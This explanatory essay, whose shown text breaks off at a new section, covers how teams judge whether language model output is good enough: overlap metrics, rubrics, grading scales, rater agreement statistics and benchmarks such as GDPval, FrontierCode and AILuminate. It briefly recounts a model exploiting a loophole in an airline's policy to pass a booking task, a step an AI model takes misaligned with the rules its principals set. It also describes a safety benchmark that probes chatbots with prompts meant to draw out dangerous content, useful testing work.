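# Deciding when a language model's output is good enough: quality thresholds, grading scales and rater bias

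## What grading a model's output involves, and why no standard metric settles it

Organisations use language models, which are programs that produce text in answer to a request, to summarise documents, answer customers, write code and draft reports. Evaluation means grading a model's output to decide whether it is good enough to use. For some tasks a program can check the output, because only one answer is right. Most writing tasks have no single right answer, so whoever puts the model to work has to decide what is adequate.

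A customer writes a four-paragraph complaint saying that she ordered a kettle on 3 March, it arrived broken, the shop ignored two emails, and she wants a refund, not a replacement. A support team asks a model for a one-sentence summary. "The customer wants a refund for the broken kettle" would do. A sentence that leads with the ignored emails would also do if the team cares most about its own slow replies, as would one that includes the order date if someone has to look the order up. These summaries share few words and leave out different things, yet a support agent could act correctly on any of them. But a summary that says "replacement" instead of "refund" is useless, even if it is well written.

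Microsoft's *Define good output quality*, a guide for people who design AI products, gives a similar example. In the source meeting notes, a team discussed delaying a launch to next quarter, depending on resourcing, but decided nothing. Microsoft accepts three different summaries of these notes. The plainest reports only that the team discussed the delay and made no decision, and the fullest adds a recommended next step that depends on resourcing. Microsoft rejects a fourth summary, which looks tidier than the others, because it presents the discussion as a decision and assigns the roadmap update to an "Alex" who doesn't appear in the notes.

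### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of requests, such as 200 past complaints. The model returns one *output* for each request, and a *rater* grades it. The rater is usually a person; a language model in this role is called an *LLM judge*. The rater follows a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as "names the remedy the customer wants" and "adds nothing that isn't in the complaint", and picks each grade from a *grading scale*, such as pass or fail, or 1 to 5. The grades give a *score* for one output or, when averaged or counted, for the whole system. The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the output or system counts as adequate.

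Developers use slightly different words for the same things. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a "task" is one request together with its criteria for success, a "trial" is one attempt at the task, and a "grader" is whatever scores the attempt. The word "trial" is useful because a model can answer the same request well on one run and badly on the next. If it succeeds on 75% of attempts, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%.

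A threshold can serve two decisions that people often confuse. The first is whether to use one particular output. A support agent who has both the summary and the complaint can compare them and correct a word if needed. The second is whether to release a system that will summarise thousands of complaints, most of which nobody will reread. If 98% of 5,000 summaries are adequate, 100 are bad, and whether the shop can accept that depends on what happens to those 100 customers. The team can't judge this from any single summary. Microsoft's guide is mostly about the individual output, while an earlier version of Anthropic's guidance for developers was about how to know when the system is "good enough to publish". A team that launches because it likes three sample outputs is relying on evidence that only supports using those three outputs.

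### Word-overlap scores

No existing metric settles either decision. For years researchers relied on two, BLEU and ROUGE, which both compare an output with a *reference*, an example answer that a person has written in advance. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for translation, measures what share of the output's words and multi-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE was introduced in 2004 for summaries. Its common variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

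Let the reference be "The customer wants a refund for the broken kettle", and score two outputs against it:

| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a replacement for the broken kettle. | No | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| She would like her money back, as the kettle came damaged. | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |

The wrong sentence and the reference have nine words each and share eight in the same order, so the wrong sentence's ROUGE-L is 2 × 8 / (9 + 9) = 0.89. The correct paraphrase has eleven words and shares only "the" and "kettle" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (9 + 11) = 0.20. BLEU in its usual form multiplies the fractions of an output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference. The paraphrase has no two-word run in common with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

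Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) make the same point in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* with a summary of the Apollo 11 mission. A near-copy of the reference in which the astronauts land on Mars gets a higher ROUGE score than a correct paraphrase. They still see some use for ROUGE where a good answer must contain certain terms, and they recommend several differently worded references for each request. More references would raise the kettle paraphrase's score, but the near-copy would still score high because it matches the original reference almost word for word.

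In *When to know LLM model is good enough?*, a post on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, the user fridaki asked whether a BLEU score of, say, 0.5 meant that a model was ready to show to a client. The reply was that no universal threshold exists and that 0.5 may be excellent for one project and insufficient for another. A threshold of 0.5 would also have passed the incorrect kettle summary, which scored 0.60.

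*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that earlier work on question answering counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. But the right cut-off depends on the data and the model, because a wordy model can score low on correct answers when the reference answers are short. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the 0.3 rule against human judgment. Three annotators graded 200 answers, and agreement with their consensus was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for an LLM judge. Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but only about 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as wrong were actually wrong. The gap would be narrower on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

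A metric's errors also distort any results that depend on its scores. The same study re-examined methods for detecting false answers that had looked good when ROUGE was used to label which answers were false. On a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, one detector's score on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when an LLM judge supplied the labels instead.

Overlap scores are now largely out of use as measures of correctness. Some of their successors compare meaning by turning both texts into numerical vectors, and others use a model trained to detect whether one statement contradicts another. The most flexible successor is the LLM judge, which can apply a rubric. In *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic language models, an LLM judge's scores correlated highly with human grades in every category of task, while the correlations for ROUGE and BLEU were low on average and varied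 widely. LLM judges also have faults. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), one strongly preferred AI-written stories to human-written ones, though people found the two about equally good. An LLM judge's scores also still need a threshold. The study that dropped the 0.3 rule for ROUGE had a model rate each answer from 0 to 100 instead, and set the new threshold at 70.

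### Perplexity and public benchmarks

*Perplexity* needs no reference at all. It measures how well a model predicts a text, word by word. If the model gives the words of a text of length N the probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

A model that gives every word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing models during training, but it is of little use for grading the complaint summary, because a sentence can be fluent, predictable and false. Rudd and colleagues give the example of a smooth paragraph about Apollo 11's contribution to airline safety. The model that wrote it might assign it a high probability, even though it answers a different question from the one in the prompt.

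Public benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare models, come closer because they do grade answers, but the answers are to somebody else's requests. A model's score in law or programming is little help in predicting whether it will confuse a refund with a replacement, and Rudd and colleagues add that the model may have seen the test questions in training. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The audit found flawed tasks in seven of them, and in one set of airline bookings an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Benchmarks can also fail a good answer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than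 the expected answer.

### What developers now tell teams to do

In place of a standard metric, developers advise teams to write their own criteria. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* asks for criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant to the use. "Safe outputs" is a bad criterion, in its example, and fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs flagged by a content filter is a good one. A fuller example, for a system that labels the mood of tweets, sets several requirements at once:

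- an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of at least 0.85
- 99.5% of outputs free of toxic language
- 90% of errors merely inconvenient and not "egregious"
- 95% of responses in under 200 milliseconds

This is good advice about the form of a threshold, but it doesn't explain how strict the threshold should be. The two examples allow toxic outputs at rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, without giving a reason for either. Anthropic notes that a real team would also have to define "inconvenience" and "egregious", and most of the disagreement would be over those definitions. It suggests basing the numbers on industry benchmarks, earlier experiments, research and expert knowledge. Its list of example metrics still includes BLEU and perplexity.

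Microsoft's reviewers first check whether the output is grounded, meaning that the available information supports everything in it. If it is, they then check whether it is complete, relevant, useful and open about what is uncertain. Grounding is therefore a *gate*, a requirement an output must meet whatever its other scores. Microsoft also warns against using one set of criteria for every kind of output, since a summary should preserve what people said and a recommendation should help the reader choose.

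Anthropic ranks grading methods by speed and scale. Code comes first, where a rule can decide, followed by an LLM judge. Human grading comes last, and Anthropic says to "avoid if possible" because it is slow and expensive. But it also tells teams to test an LLM judge for reliability before relying on it, and that test needs human grades as the reference. Anthropic's rule of thumb for whether those grades are reliable enough is that two experts, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

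### Measuring whether raters agree

The simplest check on that rule is *percentage agreement*, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same grade. It can mislead badly. The statistician Martin Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives an artificial example that carries over to the complaint summaries. Raters A and B each grade the same 100 outputs:

| | B: pass | B: fail | Total |
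|---|---|---|---|
| **A: pass** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A: fail** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 80 of 100 outputs. If we swap B for a rater C who passes everything without reading it, agreement with A is still 80%, because A passed 80 of the outputs.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater gave grades at their usual rates but ignored the output. A and B each pass 80% of outputs, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. For A and C, chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 0.80, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

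Kappa also depends on how many of the outputs are good. Imagine two raters who each judge correctly 90% of the time and err independently. They agree on 82% of outputs, whatever share of the outputs is good. By Bland's formula for this case, their kappa is 0.64 if half the outputs are good and 0.25 if 95% are. A team that improved its system that much would see kappa fall, even though its raters were as accurate as before. In real data, too, kappa can be well below raw agreement. McHugh, writing for medical laboratories, cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, reports a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. McHugh advises reporting both numbers, which seems right because either can mislead on its own.

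Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a scale of 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for close grades, as does Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that also handles more than two raters and missing grades. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 on two qualities. The unweighted coefficient was lower than alpha on both because it gave no credit for adjacent grades.

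Where grades are numbers, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the things graded:

ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate the coefficient with a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, which gives 0.43. They count ten forms of the coefficient, and the choice between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" forms matters a great deal for thresholds. Suppose rater A grades four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B, who is stricter, grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The consistency form is unaffected by the constant gap and gives a perfect 1, while the absolute agreement form, for single raters, gives 0.77. With a passing threshold of 4, A passes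 two summaries and B passes one, so they disagree about whether one summary is good enough despite their perfect consistency score.

### No established threshold for agreement

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) provides the scale usually used to interpret kappa. A kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect", above 0.60 "substantial", above 0.40 "moderate" and above 0.20 "fair". Anything lower is "slight", or "poor" if it is negative. A team with a kappa of 0.37 therefore has "fair" agreement. Bland finds "almost perfect" too good to be true and prefers a variant by the statistician Douglas Altman, which keeps the same bands but calls the top two "very good" and "good".

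Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent in one worked example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not base the labels on any study of how the level of kappa affects decisions based on it.

Half a century later the labels are still in use. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the scale to interpret agreement between people and a model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It calls kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 between the judges and human consensus "substantial" and one of 0.56 "moderate". For the judge with the "moderate" score, agreement was only 0.34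 on one of the seven criteria, and that criterion may be the most important one in a safety test.

Caban calls the use of these labels as a standard for LLM judges "a category error", because the scale developed around human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban is right to reject the standard, but the reason given is slightly off. Kappa works the same way whether the second rater is a person or a program, and the labels had no firm basis for human raters either. McHugh objected to them on those grounds, arguing that in health care any kappa below 0.60 shows inadequate agreement.

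Caban proposes his own cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 where the grades decide on deployment or legal compliance. Setting higher cut-offs for higher stakes is an improvement, but the particular values are still conventions, and his survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents shows how hard they are to meet. Its firmest result is that 26 of the papers report no chance-corrected agreement, which Caban and three LLM raters judged with an alpha of 0.834. His larger claim, that about 80% of the papers misuse or omit such statistics, depends on judgments for which the same four raters reached only 0.549, below his lowest cut-off. He also chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so neither share is an estimate for the whole field.

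Koo and Li likewise suggest bands for the intraclass correlation, though they write that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability". They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They insist on taking the coefficient's margin of error into account when applying the bands, which is sensible for kappa as well. For raters A and B above, with 100 outputs, kappa's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, which is from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

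Bland says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the grades will be used. A team with a threshold can measure agreement on the pass or fail decision itself. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal problems, computes kappa this way because two sets of grades can correlate closely and still disagree about which outputs pass. The four cells of the complaint table show such disagreement more directly. Of the 20 summaries that A failed, B passed 10. If a bad summary only means that the support agent spends a minute rereading, the shop can probably accept that disagreement. If it leads the shop to send a customer a second kettle instead of a refund, the team needs a clearer rubric before it can trust either rater's pass rate.

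## What "good enough" can mean

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for settling on something good enough. In the mid-1950s he described a person who sets an *aspiration level*, the least that would satisfy them, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. For example, a homeowner who has decided that £300,000 is enough accepts the first offer of at least that much. Getting the best price would mean waiting for every offer, without knowing when the last one had come in. Simon thought that people rarely have the information or the time to find the best option. In his account, the aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

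Suppose each draft of a complaint summary has an independent 75% chance of being adequate, and a support agent reads drafts until she finds an adequate one. She reads 1/0.75, or about 1.33, drafts on average. If she instead asks for four drafts and picks the best, she reads all four. The best of four will usually be a better summary, but she gains nothing from the extra reading if it leads to the same refund.

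Simon's rule needs an aspiration level and doesn't supply one. For a model's output, people take it from four different standards:

- *Fitness for a use*: the recipient can act on the output as it is, or after a stated amount of editing, such as five minutes.
- *Comparison with people*: the output is as good as a competent person's work.
- *Comparison with an alternative*: the output is no worse than what the present system or a reference model produces. "No worse" needs a stated margin and a statistical test.
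- *Absence of disqualifying faults*: the output has none of the faults on a list, however good the rest of it is. Microsoft's grounding gate is a standard of this kind.

These meanings are easy to confuse. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center says the index measures how often AI agents produce work that a paying client would accept, which is fitness for a use. But the published figure is the share of projects on which human evaluators found the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. A client might well accept work slightly worse than the professional's, especially at a lower price, so the share of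 acceptable work is probably higher than 15.8%.

### A professional's work as the standard: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. The OpenAI researchers started from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked occupations that are mainly digital and have high total earnings. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the report, spreadsheet, slide deck or other product that the professional made in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

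For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their ranking. One comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading was not fully blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%. These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the test, so the figures almost certainly understate what current models can do.

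More of GPT-5's work was good enough to use than the 39% that matched or beat a professional's. Further experts graded a sample of the deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a grade for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Another 23% rated GPT-5's work better than the professional's. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, then 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18%, of its deliverables were unfit for use, and about 82% were usable.

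The 82% figure is a rough estimate and may be too high, because it counts every winning deliverable as usable. The experts didn't grade the winners for severity, and a deliverable can beat a person's and still be unusable. But the gap between 39% and 82% is too wide for any overcounting to explain much of it, and most of it comes from the choice of standard.

The choice also changes how much time the model appears to save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. The expected time is

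T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its deliverable, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the deliverable is satisfactory. On average R is 109 minutes and H is 404, and GPT-5's M works out at about 4.5. The researchers set w to the win rate, so the professional redoes everything that falls short of a human expert's work. With w = 0.39, T is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. A professional who accepts anything usable has w = 0.82 and needs about 186 minutes, less than half the time of working alone. Neither figure includes the cost of a catastrophic error that gets through review.

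In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI affects some parts of the economy much more than others. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is a reasonable way to track frontier models, but a shop still needs to test a model on its own customers' complaints.

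### A maintainer's decision as the standard: FrontierCode

Open-source software already has a test of whether code is fit for use. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code, and the project's *maintainer* decides whether to merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on that decision, built for the coding company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a change must do before they would merge it.

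The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies. The benchmark therefore combines fitness for use with a list of disqualifying faults, which go well beyond code that doesn't work.

In one task the model had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to a program's error output, and then use it for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would with the maintainer's preferred version. But the change fails a blocker, because if someone later redirects LOG_WARNING, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

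The maintainer's objection is valid, but the fault is small and takes a minute to fix. If a human had contributed the code, the maintainer would probably ask for the fix and then merge the change. FrontierCode thus tests whether the code is fit for use without changes. That standard suits a team that wants an agent to work unsupervised, but it is stricter than necessary for a programmer who reads and edits everything the agent writes.

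Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version and generally requires larger changes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Fable, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

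Fable's 49.1% is an average score. The share of its changes that a maintainer would merge, meaning those that clear every blocker, is at least that high, because a change that fails any blocker scores zero and one that clears them all can still lose points for style.

Cognition also checked the human-written code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found edge cases that the original had missed. One of Cognition's automated audits found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code. FrontierCode's standard is therefore what maintainers would accept after days of thought, which is higher than what they accept in an ordinary week, so a model could match the human contributor and still fail.

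### A reference system as the standard: AILuminate

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that runs tests of AI systems. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. An evaluator made up of several language models then labels each response as violating the benchmark's rules or not. The chatbot's score S is the percentage of violating responses, and most grades depend on its ratio to the score of a reference system:

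S* = S(chatbot) / S(reference)

The right-hand column below shows what the grades would require if the reference system gave violating responses to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Requirement | With a reference score of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | from 3% to below 6% |
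| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, which MLCommons deliberately set beyond what systems could reach at the time. The reference score is the worse score of the two safest systems among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those two systems therefore earn at least a "Good", however many violating responses they give.

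As small open models get safer, the requirements tighten, much as Simon's aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful. A chatbot that gives violating responses 0.9% of the time is "Very Good" against a reference of 2%. If the reference improves to 0.5%, the unchanged chatbot's rate is 1.8 times the reference, and its grade falls to "Fair".

Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-technical people with decisions such as whether to release or buy a system. A relative grade works well for a buyer choosing between chatbots, but it is much less helpful for judging whether any chatbot is safe enough. If the reference gave violating responses to 10% of these prompts, a chatbot that gave them to 5% would still be graded "Very Good".

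Relative grades are less sensitive to the evaluator's mistakes. MLCommons tuned its evaluator to miss few unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. It also does this to the reference system, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio. Suppose the true rates of unsafe responses are 1% for a chatbot and 2% for the reference, and the evaluator also flags 1% of safe responses. The measured rates are then about 2% and 3%, and the ratio is 0.67 when it should be 0.5. This lowers the chatbot's grade by one, from "Very Good" to "Good". The error doesn't cancel out for "Excellent", which has an absolute limit. With that evaluator, a chatbot that never gave an unsafe response would still score about 1%, ten times the limit.

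### Cases where the standards disagree

Different standards can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons of their outputs (1,800 points to 1,785), but Franzen notes that Fable meets the test's written requirements more often. Fable is therefore the better choice for a team that needs every requirement met.

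Three invented cases show larger conflicts:

| Case | Fit for the use? | As good as a competent person's work? | No worse than the alternative? | Free of disqualifying faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent medical summary with one wrong dose | No | Perhaps, on overall quality | Perhaps, if doctors make more such errors | No |
| A tenant's letter, weaker than a lawyer's | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if its facts are right |
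| Complaint summaries that beat those of careless staff | Not without checking | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise a patient's notes for the family doctor. The summary is clear and better organised than one a tired junior doctor would have written. But it gives the dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, as 10 mg a day when the notes say 10 mg a week, and taking it daily can kill. Experts comparing the two summaries for overall quality might still prefer the model's, particularly if they don't check every figure.

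The summary also fails a standard that allows some editing. Only one word needs changing, but to find it the family doctor would have to go back to the notes, which she was hoping to avoid. A standard that allows editing should therefore count the time it takes to find errors. In GDPval, reviewing a deliverable took more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand.

Deciding whether the system as a whole is good enough is harder. Suppose junior doctors get a dose wrong in one summary out of 200, and the model in one out of 1,000. Forbidding any system that ever gets a dose wrong would exclude the model and leave the work with the doctors, who make five times as many of these errors. Nobody should send a summary after noticing a wrong dose in it, but to judge the system, the hospital has to decide what error rate it can tolerate and how to catch the errors that remain.

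Some faults are omissions, which are harder to put on a list. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The answer is fit for use if the sale goes through on time, but a competent adviser would have warned her that she could lose the tax break if the sale slipped by eight months.

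The tenant in the second case wants his deposit back and can't afford a lawyer. Without the model, he would send an angry text message. The model's letter states the amount, the dates and the relevant law. A lawyer would have argued the case better, but rejecting the letter for that reason would leave him with the text message. It would make sense to compare the letter with a lawyer's work if a free legal advice service could see him that week. The letter must also get its facts right. If it gives too late a deadline for making a claim, he may rely on it and lose a claim he would otherwise have made in time.

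In the third case, the shop's staff name the wrong remedy in 12% of complaint summaries and the model does so in 8%. Over 5,000 complaints, the staff make 600 such errors and the model makes 400. Preventing 200 errors is a good reason to switch to the model, but the shop still has reason to check the summaries, because 400 customers would otherwise get the wrong remedy, such as a kettle instead of a refund. Doing better than a poor baseline justifies replacing it but doesn't show that the new system is good enough to run on its own.

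### Which person, with how much time and which tools?

The main objection to human baselines is that "a competent person" can mean people of very different skill. GDPval's professionals were experienced, well paid and working on material from their own jobs. A model that loses to them might still beat a new employee who has only an hour for the task. The time GDPval's tasks require is also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of five hours for the 220 public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates it at 2.34 hours.

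Many professionals now work with AI, so a model's win over an unaided expert may be a poor measure of what a firm would gain by handing the whole task to a model. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks with two sets of deliverables, one from experts working alone and one from experts using AI, so a model's output can be compared with either.

The amount of context in a request can favour the model or the person it is compared with. GDPval's requests spell out much of what a professional would normally have to work out. GPT-5 did worse on shortened versions, which averaged 42% of the original length, in particular because it struggled to work out the missing context.

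A team that defines "good enough" as matching a human can compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the work, with that person's usual time and tools. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, came close to this by testing models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they expect of human work, and the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's "employee standard".

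This reply works for an employer, who knows what the job requires. It is less convincing for a general claim such as GDPval's, that the best models are "approaching industry experts", because a different choice of experts, hours or tools would give a different result. A human baseline is still useful because it shows what people achieve under the same rubric. If the shop's staff name the right remedy in 88% of summaries and the manager wants 99% from the model, she is asking for higher accuracy than her staff achieve. That may be the right standard, but she should know the staff's score before she rejects a model that scores 95%.

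## Grading scales: pass or fail, points, error counts and comparisons

Before a team can report that 95% of its summaries are adequate, somebody has to pass or fail each one. Raters can also give points, count errors or choose between two outputs, and each method records something different. Take this summary of the kettle complaint:

*The customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken on 3 March.*

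It names the right remedy, but 3 March is the date of the order. The complaint doesn't say when the kettle arrived.

| Scale | Grade for this summary | Decision the scale suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass, if the agent only needs the remedy | Whether to use an output; what share of outputs is adequate |
| 1 to 5, with described levels | 3: right remedy, one harmless error | Which outputs to send, fix or discard |
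| 0 to 100 | Perhaps 75 | How to rank many outputs with few ties |
| Weighted yes-or-no checklist | 8 out of 10 | What to improve next |
| Errors weighted by severity | 1 penalty point, or 93 out of 100 | Which system needs less correction |
| Choice between two outputs | Better than a summary that says "replacement" | Which of two models or prompts to use |

Whether the summary passes depends on what the agent does with it. If she only needs to know which remedy to offer, it is good enough. If the shop accepts claims for 30 days after delivery, the wrong date could lead her to reject a valid claim, and the summary should fail.

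A scale of 1 to 5 can record that difference if each level has a description. The shop might define 1 as the wrong remedy, 2 as the right remedy with an error that could change what the agent does, 3 as the right remedy with a harmless error, 4 as correct but missing something useful, and 5 as correct and complete. If one rater gives the summary a 2 and another gives it a 3, they can see that they disagree about the refund rules. Nobody can describe every level from 0 to 100, and a rater who gives 75 would struggle to explain why they didn't give 72.

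Suppose the checklist gives 4 points for the right remedy and 2 each for the right product, the right fault and correct dates. The summary loses only the 2 points for dates. One that says "replacement" instead of "refund" loses 4 points and still scores 6 out of 10, though it is useless. Giving the remedy more points doesn't guarantee that an output with the wrong one will fail, so a team that can't accept a wrong remedy has to fail those outputs whatever their total.

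### Counting errors: MQM

Translators have a well-developed scheme for counting errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It came out of EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Users can remove error types or add their own. *CHORUS* (2026), which describes a tool for professional translators, reports that MQM is widely used in both research and commercial quality control.

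An annotator marks each error in the text and gives it a type and a severity. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists seven broad types, including accuracy, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. The suggested weights, as *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives them, are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. To turn the penalties into a score out of 100, *XToM* (2025) uses the penalty per word:

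score = (1 − penalty points / number of words) × 100

The kettle summary has 14 words. If the rater calls the wrong date a minor error, the score is (1 − 1/14) × 100, or 93. If the rater calls it a major error, the score is 64. The rater's judgment of severity changes the score by 29 points, even though the error count is the same.

In long texts, dividing by length can leave a critical error with little effect on the score. A 140-word medical summary with one critical error, such as a fatal dose, also scores 93. MQM users who care about critical errors need a separate pass-or-fail check for them as well as a score.

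The weights are also open to dispute. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) reports that translations usually lose 25 points for a critical error such as untranslated text. A translation with one critical error scores better than one with twelve minor errors if the critical penalty is 10 points, but worse if it is 25. The 2024 study of quality estimators compared the standard weights with other sets and found that the standard ones ranked translations most stably across random samples. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a critical error does ten times the harm of a minor one.

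MQM is slow and expensive because it relies on expert annotators, as *XQ-MEval* (2026) points out, and the annotators still disagree. For *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), which covers Korean, two further annotators checked 100 passages, and the correlations were 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style.

### Why winning a comparison doesn't show adequacy

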